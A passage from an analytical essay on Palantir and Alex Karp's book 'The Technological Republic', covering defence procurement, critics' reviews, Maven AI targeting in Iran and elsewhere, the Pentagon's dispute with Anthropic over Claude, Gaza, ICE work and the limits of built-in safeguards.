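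In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the next version from scratch, and in 2016 Palantir sued. Its case relied mainly on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The law requires agencies to first research whether an existing commercial product could meet their needs, perhaps with some changes, and to buy such products as far as practicable. Palantir argued that the Army had skipped this research and had written its request so that only a custom development project could qualify.

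The Court of Federal Claims agreed in October 2016. The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until the Army had properly considered commercial products, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. The judges didn't find that Palantir had the better software or order the Army to buy it. The Army then held a contest between Palantir and Raytheon, a traditional arms maker, and in March 2019 it chose Palantir for a contract worth up to about $800 million.

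This is Karp's strongest argument for reform, but it fits badly with his account of the Valley's lost beliefs. Palantir was eager to serve and still needed a federal judge to get its product considered, and a start-up with less money would have given up and turned to other work.

### What Karp wants the state to buy

Karp asked the Senate in 2023 to go further than the 1994 law. He wants Congress to require the Pentagon to buy a commercial product when one is available and AI software is the core of the purchase. He also wants the Pentagon to buy software from companies that specialise in it, and to test AI in realistic exercises instead of waiting for a finished system.

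Karp also wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. President Biden's budget request for 2024 gave the Department of Defense $842 billion, of which $1.8 billion, or about 0.2 per cent, was for AI. Karp proposed 1 per cent, or $8.42 billion. The increase of $6.6 billion would have been about three times Palantir's revenue in 2023. He warned that at the existing level America risked falling behind and losing the next great-power war. But he didn't explain why 1 per cent was the right figure or what the Pentagon should cut to pay for it, and a spending target fits poorly with his view that the state should judge itself by results.

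Young companies struggle with the long and costly security checks that government software must pass, so Karp also suggested that established firms could take them through the process using approvals those firms already hold. Palantir sells such a service, called FedStart. The idea may still be good, but it would make newcomers depend on a company they might want to compete with.

Washington has since moved a long way towards Karp's position. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to prefer commercial products and to justify exceptions. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, a category that only partly overlaps with AI. In August 2025, the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software over ten years. Palantir, which once sued for the chance to compete, is now the established supplier, and newer companies may have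 to sue to compete with it.

### Universities and jobs

In the last part of the book, Karp and Zamiska propose paying public servants more and forgiving their lapses more readily. They also want leaders to have a personal stake in success, as founders do, and include a chart in which founder-led companies outperform others. The chart is weak evidence for how to run a country. Founders tend to lose their jobs when their companies do badly, so those still in charge mostly lead companies that have done well. Founders also own part of their companies, a kind of stake that nobody should have in a republic.

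"The Technological Republic" calls for top universities to bring back a core curriculum on the Western tradition in order to restore a common culture. Karp has since criticized those universities more harshly. In April 2025 Palantir announced a Meritocracy Fellowship, a paid four-month internship for school leavers who were not enrolled at a university, with the advertisement "Skip the debt. Skip the indoctrination." Applicants needed test scores high enough for an elite university. More than 500 people applied, and the 22 who were accepted began with four weeks of seminars on Western history and American ideals. Liberties reports that Palantir still recruits heavily from Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, Berkeley and MIT.

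Karp expects AI to eliminate what he dislikes about elite education. At Davos in January 2026 he said that it "will destroy humanities jobs", and that his own training in philosophy, for example, would be hard to sell. He thinks people with vocational training will do well. In March he told CNBC that AI would reduce the economic power of humanities-trained voters, who are largely Democrats, and increase that of working-class men. He gave little evidence for these predictions.

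They are also hard to reconcile with the book. Karp and Zamiska regret that the share of American students graduating in the humanities fell from 14 per cent in 1966 to 7 per cent in 2010. They think a nation needs shared stories, history and a sense of beauty. Robbins, who has taught those things since 1997, agrees, and asks what place their teachers would have in the new republic when there is hardly a market for their work. The book has no answer, and Karp's forecast makes the question more pressing.

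### The 22 points

In April 2026 Palantir posted its summary of the book on X as 22 numbered points, and the post had 32 million views within days. The milder points include a request for more grace towards people in public life and a statement that the defeat of an enemy is a moment "to pause, not rejoice". The stronger ones call for universal national service and an end to what the company calls the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan. Palantir also says that AI weapons will certainly be built, and that the question is who will build them and for what purpose.

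On national service, Palantir says America should "only fight the next war if everyone shares in the risk and the cost". Politicians could well be slower to start a war if their own children might have to fight. But a draft would also let the state compel the engineers whose refusal to do military work annoys Karp.

Most of the anger was about culture. According to Palantir, some cultures have produced "wonders" while others are "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". This goes beyond the widely accepted point that some customs do harm. The summary ranks whole cultures without saying which ones it means or how anybody should judge them. That vagueness is alarming because Palantir, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, also builds software that the US immigration authorities use to identify and track people for deportation.

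In *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, Kabaservice (2026) writes that critics on the left accused Karp of wanting a "technofascist dystopia", but reads the summary partly as a call for rich technologists to accept public duties. Both readings have some merit. Palantir wants a stronger national culture, a more heavily armed state and a larger role for companies like itself, and it barely mentions what would hold any of them in check. However, it doesn't propose to abolish elections or silence opponents, and it defends religious tolerance.

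### Thin, or dangerous?

Many reviewers accept that Silicon Valley has wasted talent on trivial products. Alex Rosado, writing for the conservative University Bookman, notes that almost half of Harvard's graduates go into finance or consulting, and praises the book's call for something better. Schadlow finds the link between purpose and national identity "particularly compelling". Liberties also calls the cultural critique compelling but rejects the remedy, arguing that America is already too pragmatic.

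John Ganz, who writes on the history of the far right, thought "The Technological Republic" was a terrible book, "badly written, tedious" and full of bad ideas. In his newsletter, Unpopular Front, he also suspected it was written with AI, because ChatGPT gave him a figure of 85 per cent certainty. A chatbot's answer about who wrote a text is very weak evidence, as Ganz half admits.

Tanner Greer's criticism is harder to dismiss because he shares Karp and Zamiska's wish for a patriotic technical elite. In *Book Notes*, on his blog The Scholar's Stage, he complains that the book has "no discernible thesis". His longer American Affairs essay, *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, explains what he thinks is missing. America had such an elite after the Civil War, when industrialists, financiers and Republican politicians together built a national industrial economy. They had a political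 coalition, a shared source of wealth, and schools and clubs that passed on their values. Karp and Zamiska offer a reading list instead, and Greer observes that reading Plato and Homer didn't make John Calhoun, the great defender of the slave states, a nationalist.

Kabaservice thinks Greer admires the wrong generation, because the industrialists of the Gilded Age provoked decades of revolt against corporate power. He prefers the leaders of 1940 to 1970, whom the Depression and the war had taught to put the country above their class. Both versions of the history count against the book, because in each the elite became patriotic through shared hardship and institutions rather than sermons.

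Karp and Zamiska take sides on conscription and German rearmament, which are both real controversies, so Greer goes too far when he says that they avoid every current debate. But he is right that they never say what the shared purpose is. They take liberalism, individual rights and fairness for granted and ask what else should unite Americans, but they don't answer in the book's 18 chapters. In the 2026 summary, Palantir objects to a "hollow pluralism" and asks, "inclusion into what?"

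If the national purpose is still undecided, it matters a great deal who decides it. Ganz thinks Karp and his co-author want a "merger or acquisition" of the government by Silicon Valley, with an engineering elite that nobody oversees. "The Technological Republic" is more modest, asking engineers to help define the national project but not to dictate it. But in his 2020 founder's letter Karp wanted engineers to leave such questions to the public, and now he says they have a duty to help answer them. The book also acknowledges that the lack of common purpose has been good for business. In a passage that Econlib quotes, it says the "atomization of daily life" helped companies like Palantir recruit people who wanted something more meaningful than finance.

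William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, thinks the purpose of Karp's programme is plainly to build weapons. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, Hartung (2025) expects it to bring billions of dollars to Palantir and its peers. He would rather put the best engineers to work on clean energy, pandemics and schools. He also attacks the book's call for a new Manhattan Project to keep "exclusive control" of the best military AI, since America lost its nuclear monopoly and nine countries now have the bomb. He is surely right about that, given how easily good models spread. He is less convincing when he predicts that AI weapons will disappoint like earlier "miracle" weapons. Cheap drones have already changed the war in Ukraine, though their use there also suggests that a technology can matter enormously without giving anyone lasting dominance.

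The American Conservative raises a different objection, that Karp and Zamiska pose as rebels while the government is already doing what they ask. It cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for AI, as an example of the new Manhattan Project. Stargate is mostly privately funded and meant for commercial computing, whereas Karp and Zamiska asked for weapons, but the magazine is right that they are hardly outsiders.

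Karp and Zamiska came closest to a reply in their preface, written before any of these reviews appeared. They admit there that mixing business with national purpose makes many people uneasy, and answer that "purity comes at a cost". They kept the same 18 chapters for the 2026 paperback and added no response to critics. The publisher did add praise from the press, and the cover quotes the word "fascinating" from the Financial Times, which had called the book "fascinating, if at times disturbing".

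## Who controls the use of Palantir's AI in war and policing, and who answers for it?

Karp's plan to arm the West with AI depends on a person, not software, deciding on the use of force and answering for it. In his 2023 Senate statement, he wrote that AI should "empower, not replace, human decision-making" as far as possible. Palantir's demonstrations, and its customers' use of its software in war since then, give some idea of how much people still decide.

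### A chatbot and a tank

In spring 2023 Palantir promoted AIP with a video about an imaginary operator who monitors eastern Europe for an army. VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars But Says It Will Be Totally* describes the steps. AIP alerts the operator that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot for details and then for the units that might be involved. The LLM guesses, and in one such demonstration its guess is an armoured battalion, according to a WIRED review that NDTV summarised. The operator then sends a Reaper drone to find out more, and its pictures show a T-80 tank.

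The operator then asks for ways to attack the tank. The system proposes an F-16, long-range artillery or a team with Javelin missiles, and sends the options up the chain of command. The commander chooses the team. The system plots a route to the tank and reports whether the soldiers have enough missiles. The commander then orders enemy communications jammed.

Human judgement matters most at two points in the video's scenario, when the operator sends the drone and when the commander chooses an option. The drone is the better safeguard because it brings in evidence that doesn't come from the LLM. The commander's choice could more easily become a formality. VICE complained that the people in the video do little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its answer. All three options are attacks, so a commander who would rather wait has to think of that unprompted. LLMs sometimes make things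 up, and VICE found nothing in the video about how AIP would deal with that.

### How Maven works

Palantir has since built much of what the video imagined. Its Maven Smart System is the main software platform of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the system works.

The platform gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports. The US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images for vehicles, people and other objects, and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select a target and compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. The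 Pentagon's AI chief said this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

Maven uses LLMs through AIP. They answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official credited the LLMs with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

Speed could help human judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, they could think for longer about each target, but an army can also use the saved time to attack more targets. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, not how often the decisions were right. In one series of exercises, about 20 people matched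 the pace of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. Allies are buying it too. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November (Weeks, 2026, *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*). It plans to use Maven in all its armed services (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*).

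### Ukraine and Iran

Karp told Reuters in February 2023 that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Ukrainian officials confirm that they use the software, and *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) lists Palantir among the companies whose AI tools the country has adopted. But no public count of strikes supports the word "most", and Ukraine's forces also rely on Delta, a battlefield map that Ukrainians built.

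The evidence from Iran is better. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

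Palantir and its critics therefore roughly agree about the scale of the strikes, but the strikes have not won the war. By July the American commander was reportedly telling Washington that he had mostly run out of targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

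Sankar has also said that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now do it in four hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they had four hours of work for each strike, while one person now has about 14 seconds. Other staff may also review the targets, so each target may get more attention than that. But Feldstein also thinks the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

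In one mistake on the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited UN and Iranian officials who put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. O'Connor gives a later figure of 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

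Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Maven's role is not publicly established. Old data can mislead people without any AI, but a careful analyst with an hour might have noticed a ten-year-old wall that an analyst with only seconds would probably have missed.

Asked about Minab on CBS, Sankar said that AI does not pick the targets and that targeting is a process. This is probably accurate, but a process with many steps makes it harder to say who was at fault. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anybody checks the result afterwards.

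### Does AI spare civilians?

Karp told the Senate that AI could help armies obey the laws of war by giving them a faster and more accurate picture of the battlefield, "potentially limiting civilian harm", and by strengthening investigations after an attack.

The record so far offers little support for this claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. According to the headline, harm increased. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven arrived, so AI may not have been the cause.

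Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, but it could not determine whether the men inside were a threat. The ground commander ordered an attack that killed two of them. Their friend Barakat, a farm labourer, survived but lost an arm. He says they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

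TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now puts more emphasis on protecting civilians. Software that showed schools and hospitals clearly, or flagged old intelligence, might have helped in Minab. But Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

### Oversight and autonomous weapons

In his Senate statement, Karp called for human oversight of AI in defence, "where culpability and accountability are the core tenets of responsible action". Eight months later he wanted the Pentagon to develop autonomous weapons at full speed. Fortune reported that he thought "somewhat autonomous drones" that can kill would soon become the military's most important weapons.

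These positions are compatible if oversight means that a commander decides where and when to release a drone and what it may attack. Pentagon policy allows this because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a person's approval of every shot, and Karp's statement doesn't ask for that approval either. But a commander who launches a hundred drones can't know what each one will encounter, and can answer for the drones' mistakes only in a general way.

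Karp also said in 2024 that adversaries with equal technology and fewer scruples have "a huge advantage". If he is right, every check that slows an American weapon adds to that advantage, and an army that believed him would face constant pressure to remove checks. He has not said which checks it should keep even if they put it at a military disadvantage.

### The dispute over Claude

In November 2024, Anthropic agreed with Palantir to bring its Claude models to classified government networks through AIP, becoming the first frontier lab to work on those networks. It added a direct contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

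The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how their quarrel began. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Palantir had told the department that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Mathews reported that Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the two restrictions and accept "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply-chain risk". That designation obliges Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and CSIS described the results as mixed. Meanwhile, American forces were reportedly using Claude through Maven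 in Iran.

Palantir had to replace Claude. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI supplier and that he couldn't simply switch on another in classified systems. On 11 October 2026 Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" by models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, including Nvidia's Nemotron, with no operational impact. Later that month he said Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" but still worked with Anthropic and didn't regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

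Anthropic's limits thus lasted only until the Pentagon found other suppliers. Karp has made the democratic argument for that outcome since 2020, which is that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and the law has few rules on autonomous weapons. Palantir would be harder to replace than Anthropic was, because Maven holds the data and working routines as well as the model. Karp therefore has more power to insist on limits than Anthropic had, but he chooses not to use it against the military.

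### Abroad and at home

Karp wants "wide license" for the Pentagon but self-imposed limits at home. He justified the difference to Mathews by saying the Pentagon uses these products against people trying to kill American soldiers. He added that the Pentagon had no plans to use them domestically and that its terms concerned only "non-American citizens in a war context".

The distinction has a sound basis, since a government owes its own citizens rights that it doesn't owe an enemy army. But it doesn't explain why the Pentagon refused Anthropic's clause on domestic surveillance. If the department had no plans for such surveillance, the clause would hardly have restricted it. "Wide license" also doesn't account for foreigners who aren't trying to kill anyone, such as the children in Minab. Karp gave Mathews no example of a limit he would impose at home, where the immigration authorities are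 already a large Palantir customer.

### Israel and Gaza

In January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza, Palantir agreed a "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry to supply technology for "war-related missions". Neither side has published the contract or said in detail what the software does.

In 2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir had supplied Israel with predictive policing technology and an AI platform for battlefield decisions. Amnesty named Palantir among 15 companies it accused of contributing to Israel's crimes. The Norwegian investor Storebrand had already sold its Palantir shares, fearing that the company's work helped Israel violate international law. Palantir denies any part in Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that reportedly listed people and buildings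 to bomb. Palantir's partnership with Israel is certain, but no public evidence ties the company's software to a particular strike in Gaza.

Karp doesn't distance himself from the war. He told the New York Times that he would not apologise for giving Palantir's product to Israel, and he has acknowledged that employees will keep quitting over it. Protests at Haverford, his old college, made him so angry that he told his biographer he would never give it any money (PBA). When a protester accused him in 2025 of killing Palestinians with his technology, he answered, "mostly terrorists, that's true," but he hasn't published evidence that most of those killed were terrorists.

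### Immigration enforcement

More is publicly known about Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In 2014, under President Obama, ICE hired Palantir to build a case-management system for about $41 million. For years the company stressed that its customer was the branch of ICE that investigates crimes such as smuggling, not the branch that deports people. Amnesty International replied in 2020 that ICE had used the software in workplace raids and against relatives of children who had crossed the border alone.

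Palantir can no longer rely on that distinction. In April 2025 ICE gave it about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool that maps people ICE may want to deport and takes some of their addresses from the federal health department. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that people gave their details to get medical care, not to help the police find them.

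In May 2025, 13 former employees published a letter accusing Palantir's leaders of abandoning the company's founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism. They were few for a company with thousands of staff, but they had worked under the safeguards Karp cites and no longer trusted them. Mathews reported that criticism from current employees also grew as ICE began its crackdown in Minneapolis and other cities.

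Karp has said he won't apologise for "defending the U.S. government on the border", and for more than a decade he has denied that Palantir helps the government spy on Americans. Palantir's customers own the data, but that does little to reassure a person whose address an agency finds with the company's software.

Karp also argues that AI can protect rights. At Davos he said that it "bolsters civil liberties", but his example was a hospital that can check why it admitted or rejected a patient (Fox Business). His broader defence is about China. In a 2025 interview, he granted that surveillance carries "huge dangers" but said "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead." Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* attacked the interview. Americans probably would have fewer rights in a world that China dominated, but stopping ICE from using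 medical records would not help China build better AI.

### What the safeguards can do

Palantir builds safeguards into its products. Access controls determine which records each user and each AI model can see, and an audit log records what they do. A team of engineers, lawyers and philosophers works on privacy, and employees can report concerns to an ethics hotline.

These measures work best against an individual who breaks the customer's rules. If a police officer looks up a former girlfriend, the system can block the search or record it. The measures do much less when the customer's leaders want the search, because the customer decides who has access and who reads the log. If ICE lawfully decides to combine two databases, the access controls will be set to allow it.

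An audit log can still help hold a government to account if a court, an inspector general or Congress can demand to see it. For Minab, a complete log might show who approved the target and how long they looked at it, but the Pentagon decides whether to release the log. Hudson points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after AI-assisted strikes cause grave civilian harm. Such a rule would bind the Pentagon, which no feature of Palantir's product can do.

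Families of the Minab victims would probably lose if they sued the Pentagon or Palantir, because American law bars suits over combat. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both on those grounds in 1992. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.
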